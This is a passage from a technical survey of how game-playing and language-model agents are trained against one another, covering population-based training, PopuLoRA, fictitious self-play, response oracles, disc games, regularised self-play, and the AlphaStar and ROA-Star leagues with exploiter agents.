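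A rating also depends on which agents are in the pool. Liu and colleagues held a tournament among their own football agents, and the version that won was not the best against the evaluation teams A, B and C. They took this as a sign that their training population was less varied than those teams. Adding evolution to their simplest agent still quickly improved its results against the three teams once copying began, about 2 billion steps into training.

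Team games add another difficulty, because an agent's rating can depend on its partners. The Capture the Flag program treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, and uses that sum to predict the results of matches between teams of identical agents. An agent that only defends could earn a high rating alongside partners that attack. The copy step would then spread that agent, even though a team of two copies would never capture a flag.

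### PopuLoRA

Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, built a population of language models that set one another programming puzzles. They started from Absolute Zero Reasoner, a method in which a single model both writes and solves the puzzles. Each puzzle hides a program's input, its output or the program itself, and a computer checks the answer by running the code. In their baseline run, the single model drifted towards easy puzzles it could solve nearly every time.

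PopuLoRA trains four teachers, which write puzzles, and four students, which solve them. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared language model whose 7 billion weights stay frozen. An adapter takes tens of megabytes, so all eight fit on one machine. At each of the 200 training steps, every teacher writes 72 puzzles for one student. The program pairs them by prioritised fictitious self-play, in a form that favours even matches.

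The student makes eight attempts at a puzzle. If ρ is the share that succeed, the teacher's reward is

- 1 − ρ if at least one attempt succeeds;
- 0 if none does;
- −1 if the puzzle is invalid, for example because its program doesn't run.

A student earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. If the format is always right, its average reward is 1.5ρ − 0.5, where ρ is the fraction of attempts it gets right. The teacher's reward falls linearly as the student's rises, as in a zero-sum game, except that the teacher gets zero if the puzzle is impossible. The teacher earns the most, 0.875, from a puzzle that the student solves once in eight attempts.

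Each adapter has a TrueSkill rating, which is similar to Elo but includes an estimate of uncertainty. Every 10 steps, the program ranks teachers and students separately and replaces the bottom 25 per cent of each group, in this case one teacher and one student. It ranks them by rating minus a multiple of the uncertainty, so an adapter can be replaced for playing too little as well as for playing badly.

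All adapters have the same hyperparameters, and mutation changes the weights instead. Four mutation operators work on a single parent. One adds random noise to every weight, and another adds it to a random third of the adapter's modules. The other two split the parent's changes to the base model into separate components. One of these perturbs the components slightly, and the other deletes some at random.

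Four crossover operators combine two parents. The first randomly drops most of each parent's weights, scales up the rest and averages the two results. The second takes each module whole from one parent or the other. The third takes the main components from one parent and the remaining components from the other. The fourth moves from the first parent towards the second and continues past it.

In separate tests, the children returned to their parents' level within 10 to 20 training steps. Since the program culls every 10 steps, a child may not have caught up by the next cull. Some culls may therefore remove the newest adapters and keep older, mediocre ones.

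### Separate roles or selection?

The population did better than the single agent on tests it had not trained for. In their main comparison, Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that the population averaged 69.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 59.4 for the single agent. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems, the averages were 27.0 and 17.3. Their appendix gives a stronger single-agent baseline, which scored 65.5 on MATH-500 and 16.5 on LiveCodeBench. The population still beats that baseline on average over ten benchmarks, but trails it on two of them. The appendix also covers smaller and larger populations.

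| | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | All ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without this training | 55.0 | 14.3 | 38.8 |
| Single agent | 65.5 | 16.5 | 42.3 |
| 1 teacher, 1 student | 72.2 / 73.8 | 16.6 / 17.3 | 44.9 / 45.4 |
| 4 teachers, 4 students | 69.8 / 70.0 | 27.1 / 27.4 | 44.9 / 45.5 |
| 8 teachers, 8 students, after 100 steps | 67.0 / 66.6 | 21.1 / 20.9 | 42.6 / 42.5 |

A lone teacher and student have no rivals in their roles, so selection cannot help them. They still avoided the drift towards easy puzzles, and their overall scores matched those of the population of eight. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say the improvement comes mainly from separating the roles, and these results support that claim. The largest population was barely better than the single agent, though it had only half as much training.

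LiveCodeBench is the exception: the population of eight scored about 10 points more than the pair, so something about having several members seems to have helped. It could be selection, crossover or practice with a range of partners. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every run with more than one pair used replacement. The obvious control would be a run with four teachers and four students and culling switched off. Repeat runs would also help. The adapters in one population train together and may share ancestors, so we cannot use the small differences between them to estimate how much results would vary from run to run.

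Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that harder puzzles forced the students to develop new abilities. But the teachers, whose reward came from writing puzzles, did almost as well on the benchmarks as the students. So did the teacher in the lone pair, which had no other teacher to inherit from. Learning to write valid, difficult puzzles may therefore improve a model about as much as learning to solve them.

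### A moving lead or a cycle?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured the puzzle programs' length, depth of nesting, number of variables and number of possible paths. All four rose in the population and fell in the single agent. They illustrate this with a program the single agent wrote at step 100, which only multiplies a number by three. However, they chose it as the most trivial valid example, while the population's program shown beside it has median complexity.

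They also divided the space of possible program structures into 4,096 cells and tracked how many the puzzles had filled. The single agent's coverage levelled off early, while the population's was still growing at step 200. Part of that difference arises because four teachers write four times as many puzzles as one. Coverage was also measured differently in the two cases. The population's figure is a count of filled cells, while the single agent's is an approximation based on its running total of problems.

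The students' solve rates rose and fell throughout training, and the advantage shifted back and forth between teachers and students. The single agent's solve rate rose to almost 100 per cent and stayed there. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret the students' swings as an arms race, in which teachers find harder puzzles, students learn to solve them, and teachers then find harder ones.

In a cyclic game, however, old strategies should return, so teachers would go back to a kind of puzzle that students had once mastered and since forgotten. An arms race and a cycle can produce the same swings in solve rate, because the solve rate measures teachers and students only against each other. The growing complexity of the puzzles suggests an arms race. The growing coverage does not distinguish between the two, because filled cells stay filled and the count would not change if a teacher returned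 to old puzzles.

Some of the swings may have simpler causes. A newly made student solves fewer puzzles until it has recovered, so each cull could produce a dip. This can't fully explain the swings, because solve rates swung faster on puzzles about a program's output than on the other two kinds, and a cull affects all three at once. The alternating lead in the ratings could also come partly from the scoring. The program records a win for whichever side does better than expected, and if that expectation is based on recent results, neither side can stay ahead for long.

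Testing saved adapters on saved puzzles would settle the question. If students from step 200 can still solve the puzzles that teachers wrote at step 50, the lead has moved without any return to earlier conditions. If they fail on puzzles that students at step 60 could solve, old teacher strategies have become effective again, and a teacher that returned to them would complete the cycle.

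## Choosing whom each agent trains against

The copy step determines which agents survive, but what an agent learns between copy steps depends on its opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the training of game-playing agents as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one agent against a pool of opponents. The outer loop sets which agents enter the pool and how often the learner meets each of them. Systems differ mainly in their outer loops, and Rock Paper Scissors is enough to show what most of these loops do.

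### Self-play and fictitious self-play

In self-play, the pool contains only the learner's current version. This suits transitive games because the opponent improves along with the learner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that an agent facing a much weaker opponent wins almost every game whatever it does, so gradient descent gets almost no signal to learn from. But self-play relies on transitivity, which guarantees that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. In Rock Paper Scissors, a learner that starts with Rock switches to Paper, then to Scissors, then back to Rock, even though each version beats the one before.

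Fictitious self-play trains each new version of an agent against an even mixture of all past versions. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, suppose each version learns the best reply to that mixture and, when two throws tie, picks the one its predecessor didn't play. Starting from Rock, the versions play Rock once, Paper twice and Scissors three times. They then repeat the cycle, playing each throw three times in a row. After 15 versions, the history contains 4 Rocks, 5 Papers and 6 Scissors. After 33, it contains 10, 11 and 12, which is closer to equal shares.

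Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, judge strategies by their exploitability, the average amount per game that the best possible opponent would win from them. The best reply wins 1/15 of a point per game against the 15-version history and 1/33 against the 33-version history. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average strategy falls towards zero as versions accumulate.

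The newest version doesn't improve in this way. It still plays a single throw and loses every game to the throw that beats it. An engineer who wants the equilibrium must therefore keep the old versions and pick one at random at the start of each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Neural fictitious self-play trains such a network, and *BluffJAX* (2026), a benchmark of games with hidden information, still uses it as a baseline.

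### Prioritised fictitious self-play

An even mixture spends many games on opponents that the learner always beats. It also gives little weight to a dangerous opponent if that opponent is only one among hundreds. DeepMind's AlphaStar team therefore weighted past versions by difficulty. If the learner beats past version B with probability x_B, it meets B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all past versions C. The function f is either (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, or x(1 − x), which favours even matches. The table shows how often a learner meets each of three past versions under these rules, with p = 2.

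| Learner's win rate | Even mixture | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The first form is the usual choice for an agent that should have no weaknesses. A higher p concentrates training on the hardest opponents, and p = 0 gives the even mixture. However, a beginner trained this way would lose nearly every game and learn as little as if it won every game. The second form suits struggling agents and exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in particular opponents.

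Prioritising can also change the direction in which an agent learns. Suppose the stored past versions play pure Rock, pure Paper and pure Scissors, and the learner plays Rock 40 per cent of the time and Paper and Scissors 30 per cent each. In self-play, it would face its own mixture, against which Paper gains 0.1 per game, Scissors loses 0.1 and Rock breaks even. The learner would then play more Paper and less Scissors and begin to circle.

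Against the stock, the learner's win rate is 50 per cent against Rock, 45 against Paper and 55 against Scissors, counting a draw as half a win. When opponents are weighted by (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against each, it meets Rock in 33 per cent of its games, Paper in 40 and Scissors in 27. Playing Rock now loses an average of 0.13 per game, while Paper gains 0.06 and Scissors 0.07. The learner therefore plays Rock less often and moves almost straight back to the even mixture. This works only if it learns in small steps. A learner that jumped to the best reply each time would go from Rock to Scissors to Paper and back to Rock, which is the self-play loop in reverse.

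The other form, x(1 − x), barely pushes a learner towards the even mixture, because its value is nearly the same for win rates of 45, 50 and 55 per cent. A learner that always plays Rock always beats Scissors and always loses to Paper, so both get a weight of zero and the learner meets only Rock, as it would in self-play.

### Response oracles

Prioritised sampling needs only the learner's own win rates. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the full payoff table. Their method, policy-space response oracles, starts with one agent that acts at random and repeats four steps:

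1. Play the agents in the stock against one another to fill in the payoff table.
2. Compute a mixture of the stock from the table, such as its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the stock.

An "oracle" is any procedure that returns an exact or approximate best reply. The method depends on the mixture used in the second step. Putting all the weight on the newest agent produces the loop from Rock to Paper to Scissors, equal weights produce fictitious self-play, and the equilibrium mixture produces an older algorithm called double oracle.

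If the stock contains only Rock, its equilibrium is Rock and the best reply is Paper. Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium of the enlarged stock is pure Paper and the next agent plays Scissors. With all three in the stock, the equilibrium is an equal mixture of them, which no reply beats, so the process stops after two additions. Self-play would find the same three agents in the same order, but it would discard each one as it found the next.

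Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games, but may first have to add every strategy in the game, as it does here. This is easy with three strategies but infeasible in StarCraft, and each addition requires a full reinforcement learning run. An agent trained only against an equilibrium mixture may also play badly in situations that the mixture never reaches. To reduce this problem, Lanctot and colleagues give every agent in the stock a minimum chance of being chosen as an opponent.

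One way to compute the mixture is to use the replicator equation. The program treats the weights as population shares, adjusts them in small steps according to the payoff table, and raises any share that falls below a set minimum. Like mutation, the minimum keeps every type present. This does not test the equation, because no agent reproduces.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues study cyclic games with an example called the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and an agent at (v₁, v₂) playing one at (w₁, w₂) receives

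v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

In a disc game, each agent is a point on a disc. It beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. Results are more decisive the further both agents are from the centre, and an agent at the centre draws with everyone. Three agents at equal distances from the centre and a third of a turn apart play Rock Paper Scissors. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly every symmetric two-player zero-sum game can be written, exactly or approximately, as a sum of disc games if each agent is given suitable coordinates.

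To do better against an opponent at (w₁, w₂), an agent should move in the direction (w₂, −w₁), at a right angle to the line from the centre to the opponent. This direction does not depend on the agent's own position, so the best direction against a group of opponents is the best direction against a single opponent at the group's average position. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues use this to solve three training rules exactly.

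- In self-play, the opponent is at the learner's own position. The learner always moves at a right angle to its own line from the centre, so it goes round in a circle.
- When a learner trains against all its past versions, their average position lags behind it. The push is then partly outwards, and the learner spirals away from the centre. As the history grows, the average responds more slowly and the learner takes longer to complete each turn.
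- When every agent trains against the current population, the population's average position moves at a right angle to its own line from the centre. With no lag, the average goes round in a circle just as a single self-play agent does. Each of the n agents also turns slowly backwards around the average, at a rate of 1/n. With 30 agents, the average moves at 29/30 of the speed of self-play.

A large population that trains only against itself can therefore cycle, as a single agent can. Its members differ, but they all adapt to the same moving average, and only training against stored opponents introduces a lag. This matters for populations like the one that learned Capture the Flag, although in that case the copy step also changed the average.

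The outward spiral does not contradict the convergence of fictitious self-play, which concerns the average of all versions in a game with bounded payoffs and a full best reply at every step. The latest agent can still move out to the edge of what the game allows, where pure Rock, Paper and Scissors lie. The three solutions hold only until an agent reaches that edge. They also assume that learning happens directly in disc-game coordinates, whereas gradient descent on a network's weights would generally follow a distorted path.

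### Measuring whole populations

If agents beat one another in a ring, a tester can't measure progress by the strength of the best one. Balduzzi and colleagues compare populations instead. Suppose one player may choose any agent from population P, and the other any agent from population Q. Let A_ij be the payoff to agent i of P against agent j of Q, and let p and q be the equilibrium mixtures for this choice. The relative population performance is

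v(P, Q) = Σ A_ij p_i q_j,

the expected result when each side plays its equilibrium mixture. For example, a population of Rock and Paper facing one with all three throws does best to play Rock a third of the time and Paper two thirds. The other side replies with Paper two thirds of the time and Scissors one third, and the first population loses 1/3 of a point per game. Unlike average win rates, this result stays the same if the first population gains a second copy of Rock. In a transitive game, the measure just compares the best agent on each side.

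This measure can miss differences in strength between groups of agents. Suppose one group has weak versions of Rock, Paper and Scissors near the centre of the disc, and another has strong versions further out. Both groups can mix evenly to reproduce the centre, so their relative performance is zero, even though the strong Paper beats an opponent that always plays Rock by much more than the weak Paper does. Response oracles that use the equilibrium mixture get stuck for the same reason. Once the population contains the weak group, no reply beats its even mixture, so the strong versions never appear.

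The rectified-Nash rule of Balduzzi and colleagues avoids this. Every agent with a positive weight in the equilibrium produces a successor, which trains only against the equilibrium members that the agent beats or ties with. The weak Rock trains against the weak Scissors and learns to beat it more decisively, which moves Rock outwards on the disc. If agents instead trained against those they lose to, Rock would train against Paper and become more like Scissors, and the population would shrink towards the centre. In a game where every agent has a weakness that only a specialist can exploit, the rule can fill the population with specialists that are useless against any other agent.

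Balduzzi and colleagues tested four rules on two games, Colonel Blotto and a smoother variant called differentiable Lotto. In Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. With equal numbers of training calls, the rectified rule performed best in both games. Replying to the equilibrium and replying to an even mixture did about equally well, and the final self-play agent did worst. But when the researchers kept every self-play agent and scored them as a population, self-play slightly outperformed the equilibrium and even-mixture rules in Blotto. In that game, at least, much of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding old agents.

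Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the problem with Rock Paper Scissors is general. For any method that picks its mixture using only the payoffs within the current stock, and for any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Their alternative, Global PSRO, judges each candidate by how it would change the stock's population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stock can achieve. For a stock of Rock and Paper, it is 1/3.

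In each round, Global PSRO draws several mixtures of the stock, including the equilibrium and some random ones, and trains a reply to each. To save training, a single network plays all the replies, taking the mixture as an extra input. The program then estimates what the population exploitability would be with each reply added. It adds the reply with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate. The table gives the estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs, on 13-card Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bidding. Lower figures are better.

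| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| Reply to the equilibrium | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| Reply to an even mixture | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| Reply to the replicator mixture with a minimum share | 0.569 | 0.366 |

Global PSRO outperformed the equilibrium rule with a quarter as many steps. The best competing method, which also shares one network among all its agents, finished at 0.132. In smaller games, choosing candidates at random lost much of the gain, so the selection itself matters. Global PSRO had no advantage on Kuhn Poker, a game with a three-card deck.

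### Regularised self-play without a population

A rival approach keeps self-play and changes what the learner maximises. Its starting point is the same cycling that the replicator equation predicts. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), Perolat and colleagues showed that a penalty for straying from a reference strategy can turn these cycles into convergence. This is known as regularisation. In the replicator equation, it replaces the payoff f_i with

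f_i − α log(x_i / ρ_i),

where ρ_i is the share of type i in the reference mixture and α sets the strength of the penalty. A type that is more common than in the reference loses payoff, and a rarer one gains.

In Rock Paper Scissors, the product of the three shares is constant without the penalty. With the penalty and an even reference mixture, its growth rate becomes

α [3 Σ x_i log(3x_i) − Σ log(3x_i)].

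This is positive everywhere except at the even mixture, where it is zero, so the product rises to its maximum and the population spirals in to that mixture. When half the population is Rock and a quarter each is Paper and Scissors, a penalty with α = 0.1 makes the product grow by about 3.5 per cent per unit of time. Because the current strategy itself converges, there is no need to store old versions.

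In most games, the penalty also makes the learner settle away from the true equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues deal with this by letting the learner settle, using the strategy it reached as the new reference, and repeating. They used this method to train DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached the top three on the Gravon online platform.

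In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further with Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train. They started with a strong penalty and large updates, and reduced both as training went on. Large updates under a weak penalty would bring the cycling back, and keeping the penalty strong to the end would distort the final strategy. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also searches ahead during play, so the result does not measure the training method alone.

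Rudolph and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to better results, had a poor reputation only because researchers had tuned them badly. These methods already limit the size of each update and reward randomness, which has much the same effect as a penalty with an even reference. The team ran seven algorithms on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They tried 50 settings per algorithm and game with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds, for 7,000 runs in total.

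The three ordinary policy-gradient methods did best. Neural fictitious self-play and the algorithm behind DeepNash matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and response oracles were mostly far behind. Rudolph and colleagues leave the question open. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original version of response oracles, though dozens of improvements exist. Every run also stopped after 10 million steps, which probably hurts response oracles most, since they must divide those steps among many agents. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared Global PSRO only with other response-oracle methods, so their results don't settle the question either.

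Straka and colleagues ran the largest recent test of self-play without a stock of opponents. Their agent plays Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. It trained against its current version alone, with a reward only for winning and a bonus for randomness. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier agent that had trained with a population of three, but the two agents differed in many ways besides their training opponents.

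The agent that played on the server was a running average of the learner's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds. From round 4,000 onwards, this averaged agent beat the latest version at every check in all three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains ways of dealing with opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If so, averaging serves some of the same purpose as training against a stock of past agents. They did not train the same agent against such a stock, so whether that would have made it stronger is unknown.

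## Running a league with exploiters

A stock of past versions contains only strategies that the learner has played. If no version ever tried an early attack from the air, the learner never practises against one, however the program samples opponents. For AlphaStar, DeepMind therefore trained extra agents to look for such gaps. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the finished system, compares these agents to friends who help a StarCraft player practise. Such a friend only has to expose the player's flaws and doesn't need to beat anyone else.

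### The schedule

In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained twelve learners at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. All twelve started as networks that imitate human players. Main exploiters are trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters are trained to find strategies that no player in the league can beat.

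From time to time, the program freezes a copy of a learner and adds it to the league as a new player. The types of learner differ only in which opponents they face, when the program freezes copies of them, and how often it resets them to the imitating network.

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% all past players, prioritised; 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters, prioritised | Current main agents, or past ones while the exploiter is weak | All past players, prioritised |
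| Frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset | Never | After every frozen copy | After a frozen copy, with 25% probability |

Self-play here means games between the latest main agents of all three races. A forgotten opponent is a past main agent that the learner can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten opponents or strong past exploiters, the 15 per cent of games reserved for them goes to self-play. Prioritised games normally weight the hardest opponents most heavily, but main exploiters and struggling main agents use the weighting that favours even matches.

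Vinyals and colleagues write that a main exploiter plays past versions of the main agents "half of the time, and if" its chance of winning is below 20 per cent. This could mean that both conditions must hold or that either is enough, so anyone rebuilding the league has to choose one reading.

Suppose a main agent beats each of 99 past players 95 per cent of the time but beats a newly frozen exploiter only 30 per cent of the time. If each opponent is weighted by (1 − x)², where x is the main agent's win rate against it, the main agent meets the exploiter in 66 per cent of its prioritised games against the league, compared with 1 per cent if all opponents were equally likely. The exploiter's share falls to 27 per cent once the main agent beats it 70 per cent of the time, and to 1 per cent once the win rate reaches 95 per cent.

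Each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took 11 hours and 4 billion took 22. Over the 44 days of training, adding players only when they reached their step limits would have produced about 1,000 players. The league ended with almost 900, so most exploiters probably entered by reaching the step limit rather than a 70 per cent win rate. An exploiter that reaches the limit joins the league even if it beats no other player, so entry was hardly selective.

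### Differences from population-based training

In a league, no learner copies another's weights, so a successful exploiter has no descendants among the other learners and influences them only as an opponent. The program also keeps frozen players that lose. One that every learner beats is rarely chosen as an opponent, but it returns to regular play if a main agent forgets how to beat it. In PBT, an overwritten agent is lost unless the engineer saved a copy.

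PBT also has no counterpart to resets. When PBT replaces a learner, it copies the weights of a stronger one, whereas a reset exploiter returns to the same network trained by imitation each time. In evolutionary terms, a reset is immigration from a population that never changes.

The league that DeepMind used for its first matches against professionals was closer to PBT. It branched new competitors from existing ones, froze the originals and could adapt the hyperparameters at each iteration (DeepMind, 2019).

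### Strength against human players

DeepMind gave each of the twelve learners 32 tensor processing units, Google's chips for running neural networks, and ran 16,000 simultaneous matches for each. It then tested the three main agents on Battle.net, the game's official server. The agents saw the map through a movable camera, as humans do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

The agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, placing AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Before any reinforcement learning, the imitating networks ranked above 84 per cent. Each final rating comes from 30 games against opponents who did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and study its habits. Grzegorz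 Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to an earlier version, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

### What the exploiters added

To measure the exploiters' contribution, Vinyals and colleagues trained three smaller leagues. They rated the main agents by Elo against a fixed set of test agents and compared whole leagues by relative population performance. The payoffs were win probabilities, so 50 per cent meant an even match.

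| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The gain in Elo represents a smaller improvement than the same gain would in chess, because the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give uses e where the usual one uses 10. A lead of 284 points therefore means winning about 67 per cent of games, while on the chess scale it would mean 84 per cent.

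The second measure rose more steeply, but it counts the exploiters as part of the league. A league with exploiters has more strategies to mix, so it can improve on this measure even if its main agents are no harder to beat. Vinyals and colleagues also do not name the opposing league, so the percentages are more useful for ranking the three leagues than for judging the size of the differences.

These leagues played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and training stopped after 10 billion steps, enough for only five frozen copies of a main agent. Based on the full league's training speed, each of its learners processed about 20 times as many steps. The experiment therefore does not measure what exploiters add after weeks of training, when weaknesses should be harder to find.

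Adding exploiters also increased the number of learners, and so the computing power and variety. A fairer control would add the same number of ordinary main agents. The test agents may also have favoured the leagues with exploiters, because 40 of the 57 came from the early stages of the full league, and half of those 40 were league exploiters.

Vinyals and colleagues set aside 17 strategies as a separate test of the full league. They trained an agent to follow each one, without exploiters, and never used these agents as opponents in the league. One strategy was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base in the first minutes. The share of these agents that the main agents beat in more than 80 of 160 games rose steadily. The published graph's caption states this the wrong way round, but its axis label and the main text are correct.

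Over the same 44 days, the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues interpret both trends as evidence that the main agents had become more robust. The held-out test supports this, but the exploiters' decline could have another cause. Every main exploiter restarts from the same imitating network and has about a day to find a weakness, while the main agents keep what they have learned. By the sixth week, an exploiter could fail because no weakness was left or because a day was no longer enough to find one.

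### Human play as a starting point

An exploiter's starting point heavily influences which strategies it can find in a day. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first tries aircraft, because it can't yet control them. Reinforcement learning then steers it away from aircraft before it has learned to use them well. DeepMind describes this as a vicious cycle, in which sound strategies look worse and worse because the agent has stopped practising them.

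Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained the imitating networks on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. These networks can build every unit in the game and vary their play between games. Resetting an exploiter to one of them restores strategies it dropped during its previous attempt. A penalty for departing from the imitating network's choices keeps the exploiter close to human play while it trains. Main agents have the same penalty and, in some games, an extra reward for following an opening sampled from the human records.

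In a separate experiment with main agents only, Vinyals and colleagues added these uses of human data one at a time. The game's weakest built-in bot has an Elo rating of 418 on this scale.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating network | 1020 |
| With the penalty for departing from it | 1400 |
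| With rewards for following human openings | 1540 |

Reinforcement learning that started from human play gained only 84 points. The penalty added another 380, so most of the improvement depended on keeping the agents close to human play throughout training. Exploiters learn by the same method in much less time, so they probably depend on the human data even more, although this experiment did not include them. The penalty also narrows their search, so they are unlikely to find a weakness that only a very unusual opening would expose.

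### ROA-Star

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that AlphaStar's exploiters were running out of time. It cites games on Battle.net in which Grandmaster players, the server's top tier, easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. DeepMind's held-out test included the cannon rush, so a trained imitation of a strategy can be a weaker test than a human using it. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss, its exploiters again lost their effectiveness late in training.

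The ROA-Star system narrows each exploiter's search by assigning it a build order, the sequence of buildings and units with which a player opens the game. The exploiter keeps that build order until its next reset. ROA-Star uses two new kinds of exploiter alongside some of the original kind.

- Exploitative exploiters receive a build order with which the main agent already wins often. They start from the main agent's latest weights and spend their time refining the details of how to play it.
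- Explorative exploiters receive a build order that the main agent follows poorly when told to use it. They start from the imitating network and learn a strategy that the main agent has neglected.

An explorative exploiter could earn most of an ordinary similarity reward by building the common units on its list and skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues therefore reward it for each correct item only up to its first mistake, and train it directly towards the item it missed. An exploitative exploiter inherits another learner's weights, which is also part of PBT.

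ROA-Star also trains its agents to infer the opponent's strategy from the units they can see, and rewards them for scouting. Huang and colleagues tested the two changes separately in five-day leagues and recorded how often each final main agent beat its most difficult opponent.

| League | Win rate against most difficult opponent |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar, rebuilt | 6% |
| With randomly chosen build orders for exploiters | 12% |
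| With inference and scouting | 19% |
| With the new exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both changes | 50% |

Choosing the build orders deliberately worked better than choosing them at random, but the new exploiters account for only part of ROA-Star's advantage. After ten days with equal computing power, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44 per cent of its games against every player in either league, while the rebuilt AlphaStar's lowest win rate was 1 per cent. The new exploiters were still evenly matched with the main agent, so the decline of the original kind of exploiter doesn't show that the main agents had run out of weaknesses. However, ten days on one map with one race is a much smaller test than DeepMind's 44 days.

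Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star for 50 days, then had three professionals play 20 games each against it and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12 games against one professional and 10 against each of the others. Its win rate fell as the professionals learned how it played. The researchers conclude that the professionals found no strategy that beat it consistently, but its win rate was still falling when the games ended, so the results can't rule out such a strategy.

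### Minimax Exploiter

An ordinary exploiter has little to learn from, because its only reward comes at the end of each game. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, first released in 2023, use information that the league already has. The frozen main agent contains an estimate, Q(s, a), of what it expects to win by taking action a in situation s. In a zero-sum game, whatever is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter. After each move that doesn't end the game, the exploiter therefore receives

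r − αγ max Q(s′, a),

where r is the usual reward, s′ is the situation after the move, and the maximum is over the main agent's possible actions. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and α sets how much the main agent's opinion counts. Bairamian and colleagues also shift the added term so that it is never positive, because otherwise an exploiter might prolong a game to collect more of it.

An exploiter looks for situations where the main agent is in trouble but hasn't learned to recognise it. The main agent's estimate is likely to be wrong in those situations, so it should have only a small weight. In Connect 4, an agent learned nothing useful when it relied entirely on the estimates of an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. With α at 0.01, the exploiter learned faster than one rewarded only for results.

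Bairamian and colleagues then built a small league for *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game, with one main agent, one exploiter and no human data. An exploiter counted as successful once it won 85 per cent of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the league with the new reward produced 16 successful exploiters, compared with 13 in a league with ordinary exploiters. The best main agent from the new league won 80 per cent of 1,000 duels against the best main agent from the ordinary league.

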